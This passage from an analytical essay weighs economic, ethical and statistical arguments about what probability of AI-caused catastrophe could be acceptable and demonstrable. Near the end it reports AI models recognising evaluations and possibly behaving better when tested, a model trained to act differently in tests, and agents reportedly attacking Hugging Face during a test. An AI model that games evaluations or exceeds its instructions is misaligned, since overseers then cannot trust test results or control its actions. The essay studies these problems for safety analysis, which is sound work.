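|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1% because well-being has an upper limit whenever risk aversion is above 1. When risk aversion is 2, Jones's figures put the average American's well-being at 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Ordinary growth would also close some of that gap without AI.

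This limit doesn't apply to longer lives. Jones values each future year 2% less than the year before, with 1% for impatience and 1% for the chance of having died. At that rate, an endless stream of equally good years is worth 1/0.02, or 50 of today's years. Halving the death rate lowers the 2% to 1.5% and raises the total to about 67. People could therefore accept a 25% chance of extinction and break even, without getting any richer. Longer lives account for most of the 29% in the table.

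Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. If AI makes consumption infinite and risk aversion is 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when lives stay the same length, because there is more to lose. If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%.

Even the low figures allow more risk than other industries' standards do. A one-time risk of 4.9%, spread evenly over a century, is about 1 in 2,000 a year, which is five times HSE's limit for a member of the public.

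### A planner who tolerates almost nothing

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, come to a much stricter conclusion with a similar method. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides whether humanity should develop transformative AI, which would do every economically valuable task better than people. In the simplest case, a misaligned system kills everyone at once, and an aligned one brings rapid growth forever. If W₀ is total welfare without transformative AI and W₁ is welfare with an aligned system, the planner should go ahead only if

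W₀ < (1 − p) × W₁

so the highest acceptable probability of misalignment is

p = 1 − W₀ / W₁

With a discount rate of 3% a year and growth of 30% instead of 1.75%, the paper's table puts the extinction risk that the benefits could justify at about 45% for a risk aversion of 1, 0.28% for 1.5 and 0.001% for 2. One sentence in the paper gives the figure for 1.5 as 0.0028%, but the table lists it as a proportion, 0.0028, which is 0.28%. Recalculating it from the formulas also gives 0.28%, and the paper's discussion uses that figure too.

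The two higher values of risk aversion produce such small numbers largely because of where the paper starts its scale of well-being. For a risk aversion of 2, welfare is

W = 1/ρ − 1 / (C₀ × (ρ + g))

where ρ is the discount rate and C₀ is today's consumption as a multiple of subsistence, the least on which a person can survive. Growth affects only the second term, and that term becomes tiny when C₀ is large. Working backwards from the table, C₀ must be about 47,000. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would then be about 85 cents a year. A year of life would be worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $1.9 billion, compared with the $250,000 that Jones uses.

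The next table shows the three results recalculated with a more ordinary gap of 100 times subsistence, and then with Jones's assumption that a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

| Risk aversion | Published table (about 47,000 times subsistence) | 100 times subsistence | Year of life worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% | 16% |
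| 2 | 0.001% | 0.54% | 7.8% |

With Jones's value of life, the figure for a risk aversion of 2 rises to 7.8%, close to his own 4.9% and 7.1%. The two papers therefore model the trade-off in mostly the same way, but differ on how much better life today is than bare survival. Growiec and Prettner's general point holds up, since the planner tolerates much less risk when well-being has an upper limit. Their stronger conclusion, that the planner would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it were almost completely safe, depends heavily on the 47,000 figure.

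The same is true of their result for delayed extinction. At a risk aversion of 1.5, their planner would accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone, as long as this didn't happen for 196 years. With Jones's value of life, 63 years would be enough. Both numbers depend on the 3% discount rate, which makes anything 196 years away count for about 0.3% of what it would count for today. Whether to discount the lives of later generations this way is an ethical question.

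Growiec and Prettner also say that a more patient planner would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their table shows this for log utility, where lowering the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 34% to 88%. But at a risk aversion of 1.5, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. Jones found the same in the case where AI makes people richer but doesn't lengthen their lives.

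The choice of risk aversion is therefore crucial, and it is hard to settle with evidence. Jones finds values of 1 or below unappealing because they imply that people should take any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most estimates for individuals are above 1, but those estimates describe how people behave with ordinary amounts of money. Growiec and Prettner admit that applying them to the survival of humanity is untested. It is also disputed whether humanity should be more cautious than its members.

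### Counting only people now alive

The highest figure comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026). In his basic model, he counts years of life and leaves out money. He considers only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

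Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would increase expected lifespan if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk of extinction below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%. Bostrom adds that the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher still, since a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. His reasoning is the same as dividing a limit on catastrophe by c, the chance that a misaligned system causes one.

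The 97% figure assumes that a year of life in the 31st century is worth as much as next year. With a 3% discount rate, 40 expected years are worth about 18 and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the break-even risk falls to 44%, much closer to the 29% that Jones gets for longer lives. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, which suggests that they value each additional year less. He allows for this in a later model, but with a risk aversion of only 0.26, taken from health economics. At that level, the undiscounted break-even risk is still about 93%.

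Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at such risks, because waiting may make the launch safer. In his basic model, people should wait until the risk has fallen to

p = (h₀ − h₁) / (h₀ + r)

where h₀ is the yearly death rate now, h₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety research lowers the risk. At that point, one more year of waiting would cost as much through ordinary deaths as it would gain in safety. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the formula gives about 19%. The best delay is then 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50%, eight months for 20%, and nothing for 5%. If research halves the risk every year, it is worth waiting until the risk is about 3.4%.

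Waiting can be pointless in this model if research lowers the risk slowly. With a starting risk of 50% and research that lowers it by only 1% a year, people should launch immediately, since most of those now alive would die before the risk fell much. With a 3% discount rate, they should wait 29 years instead. The right discount rate is debatable and makes such a large difference that Bostrom's advice in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* not to fixate on the specific numbers is sensible.

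Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished system to test. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. This plan assumes that developers can keep an undeployed system under control, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Bostrom is wary of pauses imposed by governments, because they might drive the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or never end.

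His critics object more to what he leaves out than to his arithmetic. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic wrote that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems and has close to zero relevance for policy, but expected people to quote it in support of acceleration anyway. Someone replied, defending the exercise as one component of a wider moral view. In another exchange, a defender of the paper argued that governments usually take an even narrower view, because they care relatively little about people in other countries.

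The defenders are right that the interests of living people matter, and the paper says it supports no particular policy by itself. But the 97% figure is only the risk below which a launch would raise average life expectancy, and it leaves out everyone who might be born later. It also depends on a medical breakthrough that nobody has demonstrated. Bostrom calls the 1,400-year life expectancy conservative, but if superintelligence didn't slow ageing, the threshold could be closer to the 33% figure.

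### What it is worth to wait or pay

At the break-even risk, the expected harm cancels the entire benefit of going ahead. Even when the risk is below that limit, reducing it further can justify a delay. Suppose the one-time risk is 4% today and a year of research would halve it. In Jones's second model, with a risk aversion of 2 and no change in lifespan, the limit is 4.9%, so launching now would raise expected welfare by about 0.9%. Waiting a year and launching at 2% would raise it by about 2.9%. Jones says his calculations apply once people can't lower the risk any further.

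Besides ordinary deaths and lost growth, waiting to launch superintelligence exposes humanity to other threats that build up in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs these threats against the danger of launching. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which fits Bostrom's results for people now alive.

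Society can also spend money to lower the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. Jones calculates that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified if the danger falls within the next 20 years. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% is justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

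These sums depend on how much the spending reduces the risk. A programme that cut it from 1% to 0.5% would be worth $50,000 per person. Even so, the sums are far above what people have spent. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Spending has surely grown since, but 1% of American GDP was about $270 billion in 2023. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

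In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner with log utility would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year and forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the model's economy grows by 30% a year and consumption multiplies by eight in about seven years. Giving up seven eighths of it would only put people seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. Today's governments couldn't use the figure as a budget, because it applies to a society that is already getting rich at that speed.

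Some of this money could go towards reducing the danger from narrow systems. According to Gilson (2026), one of the two worst cases Jones has in mind is an AI-engineered virus in the wrong hands, and a biological design tool could contribute to that without being misaligned.

### Narrow AI as the alternative

All these calculations compare advanced AI with a world that lacks it, but a world without general AI could still have AlphaFold and better systems of the same kind. The proper alternative to a risky general system is the best that people could do with narrow ones. If W_N is welfare with narrow AI alone, W_G is welfare with a safe general system, and r is now the extinction risk from narrow AI, the highest acceptable risk from general AI is

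p = 1 − (1 − r) × W_N / W_G

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends Jones's first model to include growth from sources other than advanced AI, and finds that this weakens the case for accepting a high risk. The table uses Jones's second model with a similar change, a risk aversion of 2, and r set to zero. The assumptions are that general AI would bring 10% growth and halve the death rate. The figures for narrow AI's benefits are invented.

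| What narrow AI delivers alone | Highest acceptable risk from general AI |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond today's 2% growth | 29% |
| 4% growth | 27% |
| Half of the reduction in the death rate | 18% |
| All of the reduction in the death rate | 4.3% |
| All of the reduction, and 4% growth | 2.1% |

If narrow AI carried a 1% extinction risk of its own, the 4.3% would rise to 5.3%.

Narrow AI probably couldn't match the growth people hope for from general AI. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that narrow applications would raise growth only slightly or moderately. They argue that explosive growth requires machines to take over nearly all work, including major decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise limit growth. But a person with a risk aversion of 2 wouldn't lose much by forgoing that growth. In the table, doubling ordinary growth lowers the acceptable risk by only about two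 points, whether or not narrow AI also supplies the longer lives.

Medicine matters far more, and there the prospects for narrow AI are uncertain. Jones mentions that AI is already used in protein folding, drug discovery and image evaluation, and specialised systems can do all three. This doesn't show that they could halve the death rate, which might take a much deeper understanding of ageing. A general system could be better at connecting evidence from many fields. Bostrom doubts that even systems close to AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. The same trials would delay a general system's cures, unless it found a way to shorten them.

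Under Bostrom's undiscounted count of life-years, modest medical progress from narrow AI would barely change the break-even risk. If narrow AI raised the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 60, that risk would fall only from 97% to 96%. Narrow AI would have to add hundreds of years to the average lifespan to lower it much.

The comparison also assumes that people who choose narrow AI can stop others from building general AI. If a rival company or country would build it anyway, refusing might only change who creates the risk. If they can stop others, they could still build general AI later. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years without AGI. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then lead to fewer deaths than waiting 10 years would today. Even limited success in narrow medical AI would therefore reduce the number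 of deaths from waiting until general AI is safer.

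## Who may accept such a risk on behalf of everyone?

In the welfare calculations, a planner weighs the risk for all of humanity, but nobody has that role. A company that launches a dangerous system exposes billions of people to a risk they never agreed to.

Suppose a company's own assessors estimate that its new AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone soon after launch, and that otherwise its medical discoveries will save 20 million lives. With eight billion people alive, the risk amounts to 8 million expected deaths. Someone who judges choices only by total expected welfare would tell the company to launch, at least if only people now alive count and there is no safer option. This view applies to any probability, and it explains why people may drive cars or fly planes over strangers' houses. But the total leaves out who bears the risk and who benefits. It would also be the same if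 the AI were certain to kill 8 million strangers and save 20 million patients, which few people would allow.

### Rights and fair exchanges

Most people think that everyone has a right not to be killed. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how that right applies to an action that will probably kill nobody. If every risk of death violated the right, nobody could drive without violating it. But if only actual deaths violated it, someone could play Russian roulette on a stranger without violating it, as long as the gun didn't fire. Some philosophers, such as John Oberdiek (cited in Steigleder's *Risk and Rights*), have argued for a right not to be put at risk.

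According to the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, nobody has proposed a credible way to derive a probability limit below which a given right doesn't apply, and it is implausible to set one without considering the benefits. So the right not to be killed gives everyone a reason to object to the risk the company imposes, but it doesn't settle whether 1 in 1,000 is too high.

Nozick also discussed letting people take risks if they compensate those they harm, but after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate. The company could pay people in advance, but at the $10 million per life that American policymakers use, a 1 in 1,000 risk would cost it $10,000 per person, or $80 trillion in total. That is well over half of what the world produces in a year, and some people would still refuse the money.

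In *The Ethics of Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which other considerations can override. He accepts exposing someone to a risk only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic roughly meets this condition, since most people impose small risks on one another and gain from being able to travel. AlphaFold probably meets it too, because its risk is tiny and anyone can look up its predictions for free.

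The company would have a much harder time meeting Hansson's condition. Its owners would collect the profits, and the people it exposes impose no comparable risk on them in return. If the cures reached everyone equally, each person would be more likely to be saved (1 in 400) than killed (1 in 1,000). But the condition concerns each person's own advantage, so a good average isn't enough. A healthy 20-year-old who could never afford the treatments would bear the risk without the benefit. The condition doesn't give an acceptable probability either, but it does suggest what a developer would have to change, starting with who gets the medicine.

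People might also reject the company's estimate. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that when experts give an exact probability, the chance that they are wrong may be the largest part of the risk for everyone else. He imagines checking a revolver, finding it empty, and then objecting when somebody points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger. His objection isn't irrational, because a mistake would now kill him. Agreeing to a 1 in 1,000 risk is therefore different from agreeing to the system's actual risk.

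### What each person could object to

Contractualism, a theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that people should follow principles that no one could reasonably reject. Objections come from individuals, so small benefits to many people can't simply outweigh one person's death. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk by people's prospects beforehand or by what happens to them afterwards.

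If the risk is judged by each person's prospects beforehand, the company has a decent case as long as everyone gets the cures, since each person is more likely to be saved than killed. If it is judged by outcomes, the low probability of a death doesn't weaken the victim's complaint. Taken strictly, the outcome standard would forbid air travel, because planes occasionally crash and kill people on the ground. It wouldn't clearly forbid the launch, though, because a patient who dies for lack of a cure has an equally strong complaint.

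Under both versions, an objection carries more weight when there is a safer alternative. If narrow medical AI could save 15 million of the 20 million patients at negligible risk, the general system would save 5 million more but cause 8 million expected deaths. People could then reasonably reject the launch, and it would also be wrong on the view that only total welfare matters.

Each person's chance of death does not fully measure an extinction risk. A 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies gives each person the same chance of death as a plan that kills 8 million people at random, but after the plan there would still be children, cities and a future.

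A government can accept some risks for its citizens, as it does when it licenses a nuclear reactor, but it has no such authority over citizens of other countries. No existing institution has the authority to accept an extinction risk for everyone, and people who haven't been born can't take part in the decision.

### Counting people who aren't born yet

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could support about 10²³ biological humans. Each second of delay in settling it would then lose about 100 trillion potential lives. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should still care far more about safety than about speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically affect the delay only by years or decades. By his estimate, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would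 be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He noted that speed matters much more to someone who counts only people now alive, which is the assumption behind his later 97% figure.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord also argues that the long future makes existential risk a priority, though he appeals to duties to past generations as well. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six, with AI accounting for about 10 percentage points. He thinks humanity is going through an unusually dangerous period and could become much safer afterwards.

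Thorstad doubts that the future will be as long as such arguments require. If the risk of extinction in each century is r, humanity can expect to last about 1/r centuries. Removing all of one century's risk then adds r × 1/r, or one century, to that expected future, whether r is high or low. Someone who thinks the danger is high in every century should therefore place much less value on reducing it than Bostrom does.

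The length of the future also changes how much risk AI's benefits could justify. If a safe AI brought a single benefit worth B centuries of life as it is now, and left r unchanged, the highest acceptable risk of extinction would be

p = B / (1/r + B)

The table uses an invented benefit worth half a century. The first row starts from Ord's one-in-six estimate, excludes the risk from AI, and assumes the remaining risk applies to every century, which Ord doesn't expect.

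| Extinction risk per century without AI | Expected future | Highest acceptable risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 15 | 1,500 years | 1 in 31 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million years | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 billion years | 1 in 20 million |

Counting future people can also make a larger risk acceptable. Suppose a safe AI would permanently lower the risk of extinction from other causes from 1 in 15 per century to 1 in 10,000. The expected future would grow from 15 centuries to 10,000, so launching the AI would break even at a 99.85% chance of extinction. That holds only if people must launch now or never. If they can wait, each year of delay carries a risk of about 0.07% from other causes, so another year of safety research would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of the launch by more than about 0.07 percentage points.

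### Why a shared risk may be worse

Some economists argue that a species should be more averse to a risk its members share than to equal risks they run separately. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, explain the evolutionary reasoning. Suppose each individual has x surviving offspring and then dies. The population's long-run growth rate is

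separate risks: ln(average of x)

shared risk: average of ln(x)

Suppose each individual is equally likely to have one or three offspring. If each individual's luck is separate, the population doubles every generation. If everybody has the same luck, the population stays level in half of the generations and triples in the others, so on average it triples every two generations instead of quadrupling. If individuals can also have no offspring, a shared stroke of bad luck ends the population, whereas separate bad luck only slows growth a little. Evolution should therefore favour creatures that especially dislike shared risks.

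Robatto and Szentes seemed to refute this with a model of continuous growth, in which evolution neither favors nor penalizes shared risk. Robson and Samuelson show that the two results are compatible, because they compare the same gamble with different safe alternatives. The gamble between 1 and 3 is worse than a guaranteed doubling, but exactly as good as guaranteed growth by a factor of 1.73. In Robson and Samuelson's own model, which accounts for age, rare shared changes in fertility speed up growth when they affect the young and slow it when they affect the old, while shared changes in mortality speed it up at any age.

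So there is no general rule that evolution favours avoiding shared risks. Extinction is a special case, because a population can't recover from zero.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, apply this to how people value the future. Let m be a person's yearly chance of dying while humanity survives, M the yearly chance of human extinction, and b the birth rate. When the rates are small, the discount rates are roughly

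selfish person: m + M

family: m + M − b

A selfish person doesn't care whether they die individually or in an extinction. A family can replace members who die, so if births balance deaths, only extinction matters to it. If the individual death rate (m) and the birth rate (b) are both 1% a year and the extinction risk (M) is 0.1%, the selfish person discounts the future by 1.1% a year and the family by 0.1%. Doubling the extinction risk raises the selfish person's rate only to 1.2% but doubles the family's to 0.2%.

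In their 2026 paper, Growiec and Prettner infer that humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk their own deaths. They suggest representing this extra aversion by a higher discount rate, but in their model a higher rate can make the planner accept more risk of immediate extinction.

The paradox in the earlier paper's title is that people who come to believe extinction is more likely discount the future more, so they have less reason to invest in preventing it. This resembles Thorstad's point about a short future. The paradox is a weak explanation for why governments spend so little on prevention. The paper cites a meta-analysis in which adults in experiments discounted the future by about 33% a year, and an extra 0.1% would hardly affect that. Growiec and Prettner also offer a simpler explanation, that people dismiss a risk that has never happened.

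What evolution favours doesn't settle what people ought to do. But the reason behind the family's attitude is also a moral one, because a person who dies usually leaves behind others who remember them and carry on what they cared about.

### The people who would decide

Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the decision. They think these people's public appearances and careers suggest unusually little aversion to existential risk. They cite estimates of about 10–25% that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have given for the probability of doom as evidence that company leaders take the danger seriously but carry on anyway. Those figures are rough because they come from a campaign website's list of interview remarks.

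A leader with ordinary caution might keep building AI because they expect a less careful rival to build it otherwise, so continuing doesn't prove that they are comfortable with a 10% risk. The paper acknowledges this pressure. But a dangerous launch could happen even if most leaders were cautious, because it takes only one company to launch, and the most tolerant or most optimistic company would in effect decide for everyone. If ten companies judged the risk independently and each had a 10% chance of finding it acceptable, the chance that at least one would go ahead is 65%.

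### What surveys have asked

Few surveys seem to have asked people what probability of AI catastrophe they would accept. The best-known figures come from surveys about how likely a catastrophe is. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them how likely progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

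*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard University event answered a similar question. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range and their mean was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to come, the question was slightly different, and AI had advanced in the meantime, so the gap doesn't show that the public is more worried than researchers.

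Neither result shows what risk anyone would tolerate. A researcher who answers 5% may think that even 0.01% is too much, or that 10% is acceptable in exchange for curing most diseases. To find out, a survey would have to describe the benefits, the period and the alternatives, such as waiting or relying on narrow AI. It would also need a much finer scale than ranges like 40–60%, which are adequate for vague beliefs about the future. The limits under discussion run from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 100 million, and many respondents might not treat those two numbers differently. Even if a clear majority chose one limit, the people who voted for a lower one would be exposed to a risk they had refused.

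## Can a very small probability of catastrophe be demonstrated?

A limit on risk protects people only if someone can tell whether a system meets it. Suppose everyone agreed that a general agent may have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being misaligned. If nobody could tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 100, a developer could release almost anything and claim to comply, and a regulator couldn't prove otherwise. Ordinary testing can show that a failure is uncommon, but showing that it is extremely rare takes far more tests and is harder still for AI systems.

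### Three million clean tests

If a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, a tester looks for the p at which such a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some were claiming zero deaths from new keyhole operations. A surgeon who has operated on 300 patients without a death can claim only that the risk is probably below 1 in 100.

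Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes three million tests with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure. If each test takes a minute, 1,000 machines can run three million in about two days. If each test is an eight-hour task for an AI agent, the same machines would take 2.7 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see a failure in aircraft software that meets a strict safety target. If a program may fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights, its average time between failures must be about 10 billion hours. Seeing a single failure would take, on average, over a million years with one copy of the program, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

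Finding and fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli took data from six programs, assumed that reliability would keep improving at the observed pace, and calculated that finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, add that a fix may introduce a new fault, so the repaired program needs its own long run without failures. An AI developer who trains away bad behaviour has the same problem, probably in a worse form, because training can also change a network's behaviour in cases very different from the one that prompted it.

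Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record says about the future. For someone with no other information about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Without other evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure. A tester can justify more confidence only with other evidence, and to show a very low failure rate, nearly all the confidence has to come from that evidence. A good record with earlier products adds little. If a company's method has produced ten safe systems out of ten, similar reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of being safe, or a risk of about 8%.

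### What goes wrong when the system is an AI

These calculations assume that tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability varies widely between users, and that engineers could not predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. A general agent is an extreme case, because people will give it tasks, tools and passwords that its testers never thought of.

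An AI model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models transcripts of tests and real conversations and asked which were tests. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

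This measures what models can recognise when asked, and doesn't show that they notice unprompted or act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The evaluator is probably Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Its *Scheming research* page lists Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, as a model it declined to formally assess.

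A misaligned model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would make the statistics unreliable, even if it didn't recognise every test. If it recognised 99% of them, three million tests would contain only 30,000 informative ones, enough to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million. If it recognised every test that offered a chance to do serious harm, no number of tests would help. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, argues for more access to models' internal workings. There is some evidence that this could help. Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. However, they knew what they had trained it to do, and testers usually wouldn't know what behaviour a misaligned model was hiding.

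Copies of a model also share its faults, so a million runs of one model are not a million independent observations of m, the chance that a system is misaligned at all. Strictly, each independent observation would require a separately trained system. The table shows how many such systems would have to turn out well, using the invented dangers for the general agent and the narrow system.

| Yearly risk of catastrophe that people tolerate | Narrow system | General agent |
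|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | None | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 300 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 30,000 | 30 million |

Nobody will train 300,000 leading models to find out how often the process goes wrong. Even separately built systems aren't fully independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately still make mistakes on the same ones. The failures of models from different AI companies probably overlap at least as much.

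Finally, testers can't sample the catastrophe itself. They can count how often an agent exceeds its instructions in a simulated company, but no series of tests can establish the probability that such behavior leads to human extinction (c in the formula), so it has to be estimated by reasoning.

### Where narrow systems are easier

Some of these difficulties shrink or disappear for a narrow system. AlphaFold can't detect that it is being tested, because it has no information about who is using it and does the same calculation for everyone. It also has no goals to hide, so its faults are errors on particular inputs, and separate runs are useful evidence.

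If a system has few possible inputs, a tester can try them all. A noughts-and-crosses board has at most 3⁹, or 19,683, arrangements, and a tester who has seen a program handle every one correctly doesn't need statistics. Slow systems are also easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check the one-in-a-billion target in about 1.3 years. They caution that slow systems usually take longer to process each input. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

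Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject after 20 years and rejected the idea that one numerical limit applies to all software. A program that shuts down a nuclear reactor can in principle be a few lines long, whereas air traffic control involves huge networks of interacting programs. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible by then, but after a billion tests without a failure, the most likely mistake is in the test equipment or in the program that decides which answers count as correct.

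A system with one task can still have far too many inputs to check. For example, there are about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences for a protein of only 100 amino acids. A nuclear warning system is narrow, but nobody can test it on a recording of a real attack. A cyber tool that reads whatever it finds on a network is almost as hard to test as a general agent, because it may well find signs that the test network is fake. Testing a biological design tool for errors misses the main danger, which is misuse.

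### The chance that the argument is wrong

A developer who can't test enough might instead argue from theory that a system is safe. But Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

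Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it does, the overall chance of catastrophe is at least 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the reported figure, and more precise calculations within the same argument can't lower this minimum.

Arguments may fail more often than 1 time in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of medical research, which implies that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. That range leaves out the many flawed papers that don't need retracting. They also estimate from hospital records that 1–2% of drug doses are wrong, even though the people calculating them know that a life may depend on the result.

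The same reasoning applies to particle colliders. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low, although the disaster may well be impossible.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, a flaw might just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than reported, but a risk reported as one in a billion has hardly any room to be lower. They also say that a separate argument for the same conclusion helps, because it reduces the chance that all the arguments are flawed. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the floor in the example would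 drop to 1 in 100 million. CERN did something like this when it used both the Earth's history and dense stars. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to assume that two arguments are fully independent, especially if the same company wrote both.

The floor is much lower for a narrow system. Suppose, pessimistically, that any flaw in the argument means the system is misaligned. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the general agent's yearly floor is 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, and the narrow system's is 0.001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 10 million. Even if a chess engine's developers are completely wrong about how it chooses moves, the engine has no way to kill anyone. The best way to lower the floor may therefore be to limit what a system could do if its developers were mistaken about it.

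### Are the forecasts worth anything?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable…*, arguing that governments shouldn't base policy on any existing estimate of extinction risk from AI. They see three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, but nothing resembles extinction by AI closely enough to count. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers use physics and the record of small asteroid impacts to estimate the probability of large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. The third is judgement, which they regard as guesswork expressed as a number.

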